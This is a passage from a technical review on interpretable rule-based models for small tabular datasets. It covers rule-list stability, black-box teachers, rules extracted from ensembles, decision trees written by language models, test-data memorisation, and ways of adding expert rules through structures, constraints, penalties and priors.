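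The short lists did badly partly because they were scored by AUC. A list of four rules can assign at most five different risks, counting the default, so many pairs of patients tie. The Bayesian lists also ran on default settings. Even so, the gap of about 0.08 between the short lists and SIRUS is large, and it fits the earlier finding that rules do best when several contribute to each prediction.

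Averaging rules can distort the predicted probabilities, which the AUC does not measure. In the *Titanic* passenger data, one of SIRUS's seven rules gives women in first and second class a 95% chance of survival. For a first-class woman with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard, the other six rules give between 35% and 74%, and the average of all seven is 64%. The model ranks her above most passengers but greatly understates her chance of survival, so an analyst who needs accurate probabilities would have to recalibrate the model.

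The stability scores are also somewhat inflated, because any two training sets in ten-fold cross-validation share 89% of their rows, whereas data from two separate hospitals would share none. Bénard and colleagues prove that the probability of SIRUS returning the same list from independent samples approaches 1 as the samples grow, but the proof gives no guarantee for a sample of 100 patients. For numerical outcomes, *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) reports that a version of SIRUS was about as accurate as leading rule learners and produced shorter, much more stable lists.

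When different rule lists predict equally well, instability matters little for prediction but a great deal to anyone who reads the rules as findings. Bénard and colleagues have in mind factory engineers who adjust a production line because of a rule. They use data from a semiconductor plant that recorded 590 measurements on 1,567 products, of which 104 failed. SIRUS produced six rules with an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.71 for a forest and 0.52 for CART, and four or five of the six rules typically recurred between folds. An engineer who starts with those rules is therefore less likely to be investigating a chance pattern in the sample.

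An analyst can make a similar check with any rule learner by running it on many resamples and reporting how often each rule reappears. Another option is to find all the near-best rule lists, called the Rashomon set, as *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) does by extending CORELS. If some of these lists leave out age, the data do not show that age is needed for the prediction. But a rule that reappears every time may still describe only a correlation. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS's lists are not causal models and should not guide policy, and the same caution applies to a physician deciding what to treat.

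## Can a black box help to write better rules?

The rule learners in the previous section learned only from the training table. A black box can help them by labelling artificial examples or by adding knowledge from its pretraining. On small tables, this often makes the rules more accurate, though usually still less accurate than the black box. Language models can even write rules without any training data, but the rules' test scores are hard to trust when the model may have already seen the test data.

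### Teacher and student

The most common approach uses the black box as a teacher and the rule learner as its student:

1. Fit a black box, such as a random forest, to the 100 labelled patients.
2. Generate thousands of artificial patients who resemble the real ones.
3. Label the artificial patients with the black box's predictions.
4. Learn rules from the real and artificial patients together.

The artificial patients help because a forest has lower variance than a single tree, and a tree trained on the forest's labels gains some of that stability. They add no new facts about the disease. With 100 real patients, a tree with eight leaves has about 12 patients per leaf, so a few unusual cases can change where it splits. With 100,000 artificial patients, each leaf has about 12,500, and the tree matches the forest's predictions about as closely as eight leaves allow.

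The student can be wrong about a patient only if the teacher is also wrong or the two disagree, so

student's error ≤ teacher's error + share of patients on whom they disagree

If the forest misclassifies 20% of patients and the tree predicts differently from the forest for 8%, the tree misclassifies at most 28%. Both percentages refer to real patients, so the patients generated in step 2 should resemble real ones. A program that draws age and blood pressure separately will produce many 20-year-olds with the blood pressure of 80-year-olds, and the tree may use some of its eight leaves to classify these unrealistic patients. Kernel density sampling avoids most of these combinations by picking a real patient at random and slightly changing each measurement. For example, a patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 150 might become one aged 61 with 154.

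*Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) presents PRELIM, a framework for comparing ways to generate the artificial cases. The experiments used 30 datasets with numerical features, training sets of 100 or 400 rows, and 25 splits per dataset. The teachers were random forests and boosted trees, and the students included CART, RIPPER and RIPPER's predecessor IREP.

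Many earlier studies put no limit on the size of the student, which sometimes grew to hundreds of rules. When Arzamasov and colleagues did much the same, almost every generator made the trees more accurate. When they limited trees to eight leaves, or tuned the number of leaves, most of the generators from earlier studies did not improve accuracy on average. Kernel density sampling and three similar methods, which all create new cases close to real ones, still helped.

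With kernel density sampling, the trees closed 20% to 60% of the accuracy gap to the black box. For example, if a tree scores 75% and a forest 80%, the improved tree would score between 76% and 78%. But with 400 rows and a forest as teacher, RIPPER's rules got worse in 258 of 750 runs, about a third, and improved in 490.

Trees trained only on artificial cases did almost as well as trees trained on both artificial and real ones, so the trees learned nearly everything through the black box. Unlabeled real cases worked better than artificial ones. A hospital with 100 confirmed diagnoses and thousands of records whose outcomes nobody has checked can therefore use a forest to label those records for the rule learner.

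PRELIM trained its teacher models on the same few rows as the students. A pretrained network often predicts better than a forest on a small table, so it might be a better teacher if a short rule set can approximate its predictions.

### Asking a pretrained network for rules

TabProbe, the method introduced in *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, obtains rules by querying a tabular foundation model about combinations of one or two feature values. For example, the model might predict a 92% chance of survival for hepatitis patients who took antivirals and suffered malaise. Because this is above 80%, TabProbe keeps the rule "if antivirals and malaise, then survives", provided the model also rates the combination itself as plausible. CORELS, or an older program called CBA, then selects some of these candidate rules to build a classifier.

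The study compared TabProbe with two other sources of candidates. FP-Growth, a conventional rule miner, counts how often combinations occur in the table. Aerial+ trains a neural network on the table alone. The small tables were five medical datasets with 72 to 155 rows, and the larger ones had 286 to 8,124 rows. The accuracies come from five-fold cross-validation:

| Source of candidate rules | Candidates, small tables | Accuracy | Candidates, larger tables | Accuracy |
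|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabProbe with TabPFN-2.5 | 657 | 84.5% | 8,719 | 86.5% |
| FP-Growth, best setting | 934 | 83.5% | 44,424 | 88.1% |
| Aerial+ | 579 | 80.7% | 9,095 | 87.6% |

The five small tables have 551 rows between them, so TabPFN-2.5's lead over FP-Growth is about five patients, too few to show that TabPFN-2.5's rules are better. FP-Growth's score is also from the best of five settings, and the worst scored 79.7%. TabPFN-2.5 was itself the best of three pretrained networks. Its lead over Aerial+ is larger, and the other two pretrained networks also beat Aerial+, which suggests that pretraining helps when a table has only about 100 rows.

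On the small tables, TabPFN-2.5's rules were correct for about 86% of the cases they covered, compared with 90% to 92% for FP-Growth's, but classifiers built from the two sets of rules predicted new cases about equally well. According to the study, FP-Growth's rules partly fit chance patterns in the table. A miner that works by counting will accept a rule if it holds for all of the few patients it covers, while a pretrained network also uses patterns it learned from other tables.

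The main experiment compares sources of rules but leaves out TabPFN-2.5's own predictions, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost when the network's knowledge is reduced to a short list of rules.

### Taking rules out of an ensemble

A third approach uses rules that are already inside the black box. An ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, contains 32,000 rules, one for each leaf. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) proposes a method that selects a few of these rules, shortens some by dropping their last conditions, and gives each a new weight. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply, as in a point score.

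Liu and colleagues tested the extracted rules on 25 datasets with numerical outcomes, using R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. With only ten rules, the median loss in R² compared with the full ensemble was about 10%, which would lower an R² of 0.50 to 0.45. The extracted rules also did better than FIGS and than single trees trained on the ensemble's predictions. In this comparison, reusing the ensemble's rules worked better than having a student model learn new ones. Liu and colleagues think this is because a sum of separate rules is more flexible than a small tree.

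In one example, the task is to predict household income from 15,000 features with only 4,000 survey respondents, so data is scarce relative to the number of features. A small tree had an R² of 0.28, boosted trees had 0.55, and ten rules taken from the boosted trees had 0.50. In another example, with 21,023 stays in intensive care, ten rules predicted the length of stay almost as well as 1,000 trees (0.31 against 0.32), and much better than a single tree (0.21). One of the ten rules adds 1.86 days to the predicted stay if the patient has more than 21 different diagnosis codes.

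These results show that ten rules can keep most of an ensemble's accuracy, but the experiment did not shrink the training sets. Picking ten rules out of thousands is another search that can overfit. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound with a term proportional to

K × D × ln(e × n × p) / n

where K is the number of rules, D the depth of the trees, n the number of rows and p the number of features. For ten rules from trees three levels deep, with 20 features, this expression is 2.6 at 100 rows and 0.04 at 10,000. The bound leaves out a constant factor, so only the ratio is informative, but it suggests that the selection is much less reliable on the smaller table.

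### A network pretrained to write rules

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) skips the translation step by pretraining a network that outputs a rule set directly. The pretraining data were synthetic tables of 24 to 48 rows, with labels from random rule sets of up to six rules, each with up to four conditions. The network receives statistics on each possible condition, such as how often it holds among positive and among negative cases. Its input doesn't include the features' names, so it can work on a table from any field.

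Phua compared it with models trained separately on each of 14 public datasets. All of them learned from about a fifth of the rows, and all features were yes/no, with numeric ones split at the median.

| Model | Average accuracy, 14 datasets | Diabetes | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phua's network | 69.7% | 68.0% | 88.3% |
| RIPPER | 75.5% | 66.8% | 88.3% |
| Decision tree | 79.8% | 65.3% | 89.3% |
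| XGBoost | 82.2% | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| EBM | 82.7% | 66.9% | 93.0% |

The network was 13 points behind the EBM on average. Twelve of the datasets had more features than any table the network was pretrained on, and it did better on the other two, diabetes and breast cancer. On diabetes, it had the highest accuracy of all nine models with the rule "if glucose and age are both above the median, then diabetes". But always predicting "no diabetes" would have been right about 65% of the time, so none of the models had learned much.

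The network's main strength was its resistance to noise. Flipping 30% of the labels cut a decision tree's accuracy from 100% to 70%, but the network's only from 92% to 87%. The network was less reliable at recovering the rules behind the data. When four rules with three conditions each had generated the labels, it found a logically equivalent rule set only 24% of the time, although its predictions were usually accurate. Its rules therefore may not describe the process that generated the data.

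### Decision trees written by language models

Phua's network does not use the meaning of the features, but a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can draw on text about them. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2024) gave four language models the names of the features and the outcome, and asked for a decision tree at most two levels deep. The models received no patient data, so their trees had no variance due to the training sample, like the managers' nine-month rule for inactive customers. Any error came from what the models had already learned about the subject.

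On 15 datasets with at most 500 rows, the language models' trees did worse on average than optimal trees learned from data. The median difference in F1 ranged from 0.15 to 0.22, depending on the model. Part of the reason is that Knauer and colleagues had admitted a public dataset only if a shallow tree could fit it well, which favours learning from data. On four of the 15 datasets, though, trees written without data did clearly better. Two of these were private clinical datasets that no language model could have seen:

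| Model | Knee injury, 34 patients | Pain after injury, 82 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Tree written by GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Tree written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Tree written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Tree written by o1-preview | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Optimal tree learned from data | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| TabPFN, first version | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The knee result is weaker than it looks because only one of the four language models, GPT-4o, beat the tree learned from data, and each test set had only 11 or 12 patients. An analyst could not have known in advance to choose GPT-4o. The pain result is more convincing because all four models beat the learned tree, by 0.14 to 0.17. But the early version of TabPFN, trained on about 55 patients, did better than all four.

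Knowledge from the language models can also improve a black box. When Knauer and colleagues gave a small neural network the questions from o1-preview's trees as extra features, its F1 on the knee data rose from 0.38 to 0.66. All four language models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A language model can also help build a tree one split at a time. In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) follow CART's procedure, which chooses splits using the Gini index, the chance that two random cases from the same group have different labels. They ask a language model to estimate the probabilities for this calculation instead of counting patients. They report that the trees were competitive with trees learned from data.

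### Rules from a handful of examples

*Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) combines a language model's knowledge with 4, 8 or 16 labelled examples. Its method, FeatLLM, first prompts GPT-3.5 to describe how each feature is likely to affect the outcome, then gives it the examples and prompts it for ten rules per class. A linear model learns a weight for each rule from the same examples. FeatLLM repeats the whole process 20 times and averages the predictions.

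With two classes, this adds up to 400 rules, far too many to read. Han and colleagues also measured how much accuracy FeatLLM loses without the averaging, which leaves about 20 rules. Combining their figures for all 13 datasets gives these average AUCs:

| Model | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatLLM, 20 runs averaged | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| FeatLLM, one run | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
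| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| XGBoost | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The readable version beat logistic regression with four examples, roughly matched it with eight, and did worse with 16. The language model's knowledge therefore replaced only a handful of examples, unless FeatLLM averaged hundreds of rules. With four examples, XGBoost's AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance, so beating it at that size doesn't show that a method predicts well.

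The language model was more clearly useful for choosing features. Han and colleagues added irrelevant columns from a census dataset to a heart-disease dataset and trained on eight examples. FeatLLM's performance fell less than the other methods' did, and only 1% to 2% of its rules used the added columns. Added columns misled FeatLLM more easily when they came from a related subject.

A language model can also supply a prior instead of a rule. Suppose it expects fever to have a weight of 1.5 in a logistic regression, with a standard error of 0.5, while 20 patients give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 1. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives

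(1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.3

If 500 patients gave the same estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, the combined weight would be 0.64. More data can thus gradually correct a mistaken prior, whereas a tree that the language model wrote without data keeps its mistakes until someone revises it.

### When the model has already seen the test data

Many benchmarks use public datasets that have been on the internet for decades, often with the labels. A language model may have memorised some of their rows. Suppose it has memorised the labels of 60% of the test patients and predicts 70% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, which a researcher could wrongly attribute to medical knowledge. At a new hospital, where it has memorised none of the labels, its accuracy would be 70%.

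Bordt, Nori and colleagues developed tests for whether a language model has memorised a dataset, and Knauer and colleagues applied them to their 13 public datasets. The tests check, for example, whether a model can list a dataset's features, reproduce the beginning of its file or complete randomly chosen rows. At least one of the four models reproduced information about the features for 54% of the datasets and showed partial memorisation for 62%. A model that shows no memorisation in these tests may still have been trained on the dataset, since the prompts may have failed to bring out rows it memorised.

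Memorisation does not seem to have helped the language models write good trees. On the ten public datasets that the models showed signs of knowing or having memorised, their trees had median F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.62, compared with 0.74 for optimal trees learned from data. Remembering individual rows may not help much in choosing a tree's two or three questions. But a model could still benefit from having read which features past studies of the same dataset found important.

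Han and colleagues included two real datasets that became available only after September 2023, too late for GPT-3.5's training. With four training examples, FeatLLM's average AUC on these was only 0.01 higher than logistic regression's, compared with 0.11 higher on seven older public datasets. We would expect this difference if memorisation explained much of FeatLLM's advantage, but two datasets are too few to establish that. The small gain could also have other causes, since GPT-3.5 may have learned little about soybean yields, the subject of one dataset, and logistic regression already had an AUC of 0.92 on the other.

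FeatLLM was also tested on two synthetic datasets that no model could have memorised. With four examples, it had an AUC of 0.99 at recognising types of number sequence and 1.00 at judging the concentration of mixed solutions, compared with 0.67 and 0.73 for logistic regression. These results show that a language model can contribute real knowledge, but in both tasks this was knowledge of exact mathematical rules, which few diseases follow.

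The problem also affects tabular foundation models whose pretraining includes real tables, such as TabDPT, one of the three networks in the TabProbe study. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* introduces a method for detecting whether a model was pretrained on a particular table, and reports reliable detection in several cases. Phua's network was trained only on synthetic tables, so it cannot have memorised the public datasets in its benchmark.

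## When do rules supplied by experts improve a model?

An expert's rule, such as the physician's rule about pneumonia without fever in the elderly, can add information that a small dataset lacks. In several experiments, supplied rules reduced the number of labelled examples a model needed. The benefit usually shrank as the researchers added examples, and the improved model was usually still a black box.

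There are four common ways to put a rule into a model:

- build the model from the rule, then let training change it (a starting structure)
- forbid any model that breaks the rule (a hard constraint)
- add a cost to the training loss when the model's outputs break the rule (a penalty, which makes the rule a soft constraint)
- give the rule a weight in the model and state in advance how large that weight is likely to be (a prior)

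### Rules as a starting structure

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, turned rules into a neural network and then trained the network on examples. Their method, KBANN, represents each rule by one unit of the network. The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1:

output = 1 / (1 + e^−(weighted sum − threshold))

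Each condition gets a weight of 4, or −4 if the rule requires it to be false. The threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. For the rule "if fever and breathless then pneumonia", both weights are 4 and the threshold is 6.

| Patient | Weighted sum − threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and breathless | 8 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Fever only | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
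| Neither | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0.002 |

Another unit represents "if fever and over 65 then pneumonia" in the same way. A final unit combines the two. Its weights are 4 and its threshold is only 2, because either rule is enough for a diagnosis. Patient 3 has a fever and is over 65, so the two rule units give 0.12 and 0.88. The final unit calculates 4 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.88 − 2 = 2, which again becomes 0.88. With a cutoff of 0.5, the untrained network classifies every patient as the two-rule set does.

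KBANN then adds connections that are not in the rules, such as one from age to the fever-and-breathlessness unit, and gives them weights close to zero. Training on the examples adjusts all the weights, which can loosen a condition that is too strict or add one that is missing.

Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come just before a gene. They had 106 sequences of 57 letters each, half of them promoters. Each position can hold one of four letters, which gives 228 yes/no features, or about two per example. They also had 14 rules from the biological literature, which require certain letters at certain positions, such as TTGACA starting 36 positions before the gene. On their own, the rules were too strict to recognise any of the 53 promoters, so they classified only half of the sequences correctly.

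Even so, KBANN made fewer errors than an ordinary neural network, a decision tree and four other methods that learned from the examples alone. The researchers trained on 105 sequences, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every sequence. Vidal's lecture slides, *Combining Inductive and Analytical Learning*, list four errors for KBANN and eight for the ordinary network.

That gap is too small to be conclusive. Even if KBANN's four errors were all among the network's eight, the p-value would be 12.5%. Towell and Shavlik report a significant difference, but they repeated the training on the same 106 sequences in different orders and with different starting weights, so their test does not account for chance in which sequences were sampled. They also did not prune the decision tree, which probably made it less accurate.

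The learning curves are stronger evidence. The researchers held out 26 sequences and trained on up to 80. On the smallest training sets, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed only about 15 examples to come within five points of the error rate it reached with all 80, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. With all 80, the gap between the two networks shrank to about four points.

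KBANN eventually lost its lead on another DNA problem, which had 3,190 examples. The task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the pieces that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. KBANN again started about 20 points ahead, but with the largest training set it was two points behind. One explanation Towell and Shavlik offer is that the rules kept the network from learning a very different solution.

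### How rules that recognised no promoters could help

Towell and Shavlik ran two further experiments to test what the promoter rules had contributed. In the first, they kept the layout of KBANN's network but replaced the weights from the rules with random ones. This network predicted no better than an ordinary one, so the layout alone did not help.

They then took ordinary networks and at first connected them only to the DNA positions that the rules mention, adding other connections at random. The best of these networks did better than a fully connected one but worse than KBANN. So part of the benefit came from pointing to the relevant positions, and the rest seems to have come from the way the rules group positions into larger patterns. Rules can therefore help identify the features that matter even if their exact conditions are wrong.

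Other programs kept the rules readable by correcting them directly. EITHER used a decision-tree algorithm to repair the rules that led to errors, and its error rate on the promoters was at least five percentage points higher than KBANN's at every training size. FOCL had an error rate of 14.2% with 80 training examples, compared with 7.5% for KBANN. Some of KBANN's advantage came from its learning algorithm, since ordinary networks also beat decision trees on this problem. KBANN made the most accurate use of the biologists' rules, but it turned them into a model that, as Towell and Shavlik acknowledge, people cannot understand.

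### Rules as hard constraints

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. A monotonicity constraint expresses this knowledge by requiring that the predicted risk never fall as a given feature rises, if all other features stay the same. It can instead require that the risk never rise, and it usually applies to only some of the features, as *Monotonic classification* (2018) explains.

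Suppose a hospital has data on ten patients in each of four age groups, and its physicians are sure that the risk of pneumonia does not fall with age.

| Age | Patients with pneumonia | Risk from counting | Risk with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 50–64 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 65–79 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 30% |
| 80 and over | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |

The counts for the two middle groups are in the wrong order. The best fit that obeys the constraint gives both groups the same risk, 6 out of 20. That estimate uses twice as many patients, so it has less variance.

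Such reversals happen mainly in small samples. If the true risks in two groups are 20% and 40%, the observed rates will be in the wrong order in about one sample in ten when each group has ten patients. With 100 patients per group, this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand, so there is almost never a reversal for the constraint to correct.

Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012), in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, tested the idea with 1 to 50 training examples. They used Bayesian networks, which calculate probabilities from a diagram of which features influence which. For each of five public datasets, they drew the diagram and chose the constraints from general knowledge and earlier publications, without looking at the data. One constraint was that a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. They then took 50 samples of each size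 and fitted the same network with and without the constraints.

The constraints improved accuracy, particularly with fewer than ten examples. The researchers dropped five of their ten original datasets because too many features influenced the same variable and the networks became very hard to fit. The result therefore comes from fairly simple problems.

A recent study of larger tables instead found that constraints slightly worsened predictions. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared boosted trees with and without monotonicity constraints on five public credit datasets, with training sets of 700 to 829,347 rows. A typical constraint required that a borrower with more debt relative to income not get a lower predicted risk of default. On the large datasets, the constraints typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.2%. On smaller datasets with many constrained features,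 they lowered it by about 2% to 3%, for example from 0.80 to about 0.78.

If constraints mainly reduce variance, they should help most on the smaller datasets. This is hard to check in Koklev's results because the datasets also differ in their number of features. The largest has only eight, while a dataset of Polish companies has 7,352 training rows and 64 features, so a constraint that does not quite fit is more likely there. Each dataset was also split into training and test rows only once, and the smallest test set had 300 borrowers, so chance may explain part of any loss on it.

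The two studies are compatible because a constraint prevents mistakes that are common with ten training examples but rare with 700 or more. With the larger training sets, a slightly wrong constraint adds an error that more data cannot remove. Neither study covers training sets of 50 to 700 rows, the size of many clinical tables, so it is unclear at what size constraints stop helping.

A bank might accept a small loss of accuracy so it can show a regulator that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. But boosted trees with this constraint are still a black box, so the regulator knows only the direction of some effects.

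### Rules as penalties

In Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, the penalty for breaking a rule depends on how likely the outputs of a neural network are to satisfy the rule. Imagine that each output is the probability that a coin lands heads, and that someone flips all the coins independently. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the result satisfies the rule:

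semantic loss = −ln (sum, over all combinations that satisfy the rule, of the probability of that combination)

The probability of a combination is the product of pᵢ for every output i that is true in it and 1 − pᵢ for every output that is false. If a network has three outputs, one for each possible class, and the rule is that exactly one class is correct, three combinations satisfy the rule:

semantic loss = −ln [p₁(1−p₂)(1−p₃) + (1−p₁)p₂(1−p₃) + (1−p₁)(1−p₂)p₃]

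For outputs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.024 = 0.582, and the loss is 0.54.

| Outputs | Chance of satisfying the rule | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.04 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.04 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.54 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.444 | 0.81 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.027 | 3.61 |

The top two rows have the same loss, although at most one of their predictions can be right. The formula does not use the correct label, so a network can also learn from unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues multiplied the semantic loss by a chosen weight and added it to the ordinary training loss.

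They tested the method on two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They kept the labels of only a few training images. The table gives the accuracy on 10,000 test images.

| Labelled images | Digits, without the rule | Digits, with the rule | Clothing, without the rule | Clothing, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78.46% | 98.38% | 69.45% | 86.74% |
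| 1,000 | 94.26% | 98.78% | 80.94% | 89.67% |
| All | 99.34% | 99.36% | 89.87% | 89.81% |

The rule raised accuracy by 17 to 20 points when the network had 100 labels, but made no difference when it had all of them. With all the labels, the network fitted the training images so well that it almost always satisfied the rule anyway.

The logical rule accounts for only part of the gain in accuracy. The network with the rule also learned from tens of thousands of unlabelled images, while the network without it used only the labelled ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced the semantic loss with an older penalty on uncertain predictions, they still got about 90% of the gain, with 96.27% accuracy on the digits with 100 labels. They also set aside 10,000 labelled images for validation, which an analyst with only 100 labels could not do.

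The same rule could harm a model trained on a small clinical table. If the model has two outputs, "ill" and "healthy", the rule mainly rewards confidence. Outputs of 0.3 and 0.7 have a semantic loss of 0.54, while outputs of 0 and 1 have none. If a patient's true risk is 30%, the penalty pushes the predicted risk towards zero, which makes the model less well calibrated. This matters less for images of digits, which almost always have one clear answer.

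Rules help more when a model's many outputs have to be consistent with each other. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 960 examples to find the shortest path through a small grid, with one output for each link in the grid. Adding the rule that the chosen links must form a path between the right two points raised the share of answers that were valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share that were completely correct from 6% to 29%. Accuracy on individual links fell from 86% to 83%. Most of the tables considered here have a single outcome per row, so rules can produce little of this kind of gain.

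### Rules as priors

An analyst can also use a prior to express doubt about a rule without removing it. Suppose a rule's weight in a logistic regression is estimated at 0.8 from 50 patients, with a standard error of 0.4. The analyst can combine this estimate with a prior centred on zero, using the same weighted average as for the language model's prior on fever. If physicians find the rule plausible, the analyst might choose a wide prior with a standard deviation (SD) of 1, which gives a combined weight of 0.69. If they find it implausible, a narrow prior with an SD of 0.2 gives 0.16. With 16 times as many patients and the same estimate, the combined weights would be 0.79 and 0.64.

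Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used clinicians' opinions in a similar way to predict deaths in intensive care:

1. They applied RuleFit, the method that combines rules from boosted trees in a weighted sum, to the records of 24,508 patients. It produced 126 rules, such as one for patients above a certain age with low blood pressure.
2. Fifteen clinicians judged the risk of the patients covered by each rule, compared with all patients. They used a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase" and did not see the actual death rates. The task took them 41 minutes on average.
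3. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate. The difference between a rule's two ranks measured how much the clinicians disagreed with the data.
4. They fitted the weights of the rules again, with a larger penalty on the rules that the clinicians disputed.

In its basic form, the method minimises

training loss + λ × sum over all rules of (rank difference / SD of the ratings) × |weight|

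where the rank difference is taken without its sign and λ sets how far to trust the clinicians. Suppose the clinicians' ratings put a rule 80th and the death rates put it 40th. If the SD of the ratings is 0.5, the penalty on its weight is 40 / 0.5 = 80 times λ. If the clinicians disagreed more among themselves and the SD is 1, the penalty is 40 times λ. A larger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior around zero.

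Most of the published tests used a cruder version that drops the most disputed rules altogether. Gennatas and colleagues trained the models on patients treated from 2001 to 2008. Dropping rules lowered the AUC on other patients from the same data. It raised the AUC on a later release of the database, in which the maintainers had recoded some of the measurements for the same patients, and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. With only the 53 least disputed rules, performance fell again.

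The clinicians' ratings also reduced the amount of training data needed. In tests on the later release, models without the disputed rules stopped improving at around 400 training patients, while models with all the rules kept improving until around 800. This advantage disappeared when the training patients also came from the later release.

The reduction in data is smaller than it sounds, because RuleFit had already used records from thousands of patients to find the 126 rules, and the 400 patients were used only to fit the weights. A hospital with records of just 400 patients would also have to find the rules in those records or ask its clinicians to write some.

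The clinicians' input improved predictions on later data because some of the disputed rules reflected quirks in how the hospital recorded measurements. For example, staff cannot test the responsiveness of patients on a breathing tube, and the database gave these patients the lowest score on a coma scale. Among patients with low scores, 19% of those with a tube died, compared with 28% of those without one. The algorithm therefore learned that a low score was less dangerous than the clinicians knew it to be. A model that relies on such a quirk predicts well only as long as the hospital records measurements the same way.

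Cross-validation on a single dataset tests the model on records with the same quirks as the training data, so, given enough data, it will select λ = 0, which gives the clinicians' input no weight. Gennatas and colleagues recommend choosing λ on separate data, ideally from another hospital, but an analyst with only one small dataset may not have any.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed RRL, replaced a black-box model with rules that clinicians had reviewed. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, they trained a random forest to warn of sudden deterioration in intensive care and extracted 3,198 rules from it. An automatic selection step reduced these to 389, and 180 were left after clinicians reviewed the rules and the researchers retrained the model. The system raises an alarm when all the conditions of any one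 rule hold.

| Model | F1 at the same hospital |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.48 |
| 389 rules, before the clinicians' review | 0.52 |
| 180 rules, after the review | 0.56 |

Half of the improvement came before the clinicians were involved. On patients from an American database, the 180 rules had an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the forest at its default cutoff and 0.48 at the cutoff that had given the best F1 at the first hospital. F1 depends heavily on the cutoff when alarms are rare, so part of the rules' lead may come from a better balance between missed and false alarms. A nurse can read the rule that set off a particular alarm, although 180 rules are too many to take in at once.

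The study shows that reviewed rules can predict better than the forest they came from. But it had 1,702 patients, 4,608 episodes of deterioration and more than 600,000 hours of recordings, so it doesn't show that this holds when data is scarce.

### When supplied rules are worth adding

When examples were few, a rule helped only if it supplied something that the labelled rows lacked, such as which of 57 DNA positions to look at or a way to learn from unlabelled images. The intensive-care ratings did not help when the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, because those records already contained whatever helped to predict the patients' outcomes.

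The rules did not have to be accurate if training could correct them. The promoter rules were far too strict, but training on examples loosened them. However, KBANN did worse than an ordinary network when its rules contained enough errors. Training cannot loosen a hard constraint, so hard constraints suit only knowledge that experts are nearly certain of. The direction of an effect is often safer to impose as a constraint than an exact cutoff.

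Experts also need a rule to offer. Srinivas, Niemeijer and Köster (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason* that useful rules are often unavailable for real image-recognition tasks. Clinicians can more easily say which measurements matter, and the intensive-care ratings took 41 minutes, far less time than collecting hundreds more cases would take.

Towell and Shavlik, Xu and colleagues, and Koklev all added knowledge to models that remained black boxes. A black box can therefore use the same expertise as a readable rule set, so their results do not show that the rule set can match it. If a hospital compares its physicians' rules with a neural network trained only on tabular data, only the rules benefit from the physicians' knowledge. A fairer test would also give the network the rules, for example as extra features. None of these researchers added rules to a pretrained tabular network, whose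 prior may already make up for some of the missing data.

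## When do supplied rules bias the predictions?

A supplied rule can make up for missing training examples, but a wrong rule biases the predictions, and more examples do not always remove that bias. Whether a rule helps overall depends on how wrong it is, how much weight it has in the model and how many examples there are.

### How wrong can a rule be and still help?

Suppose physicians put the risk of pneumonia in some group of patients at r, while the true risk is p. The hospital has records of n patients from the group, and k of them had pneumonia. An analyst can combine the two sources by counting the physicians' rule as m imaginary patients with an illness rate of r:

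estimate = (m × r + k) / (m + n)

With m = 0, the estimate is the observed rate. As m grows, the rule approaches a hard constraint and the estimate approaches r.

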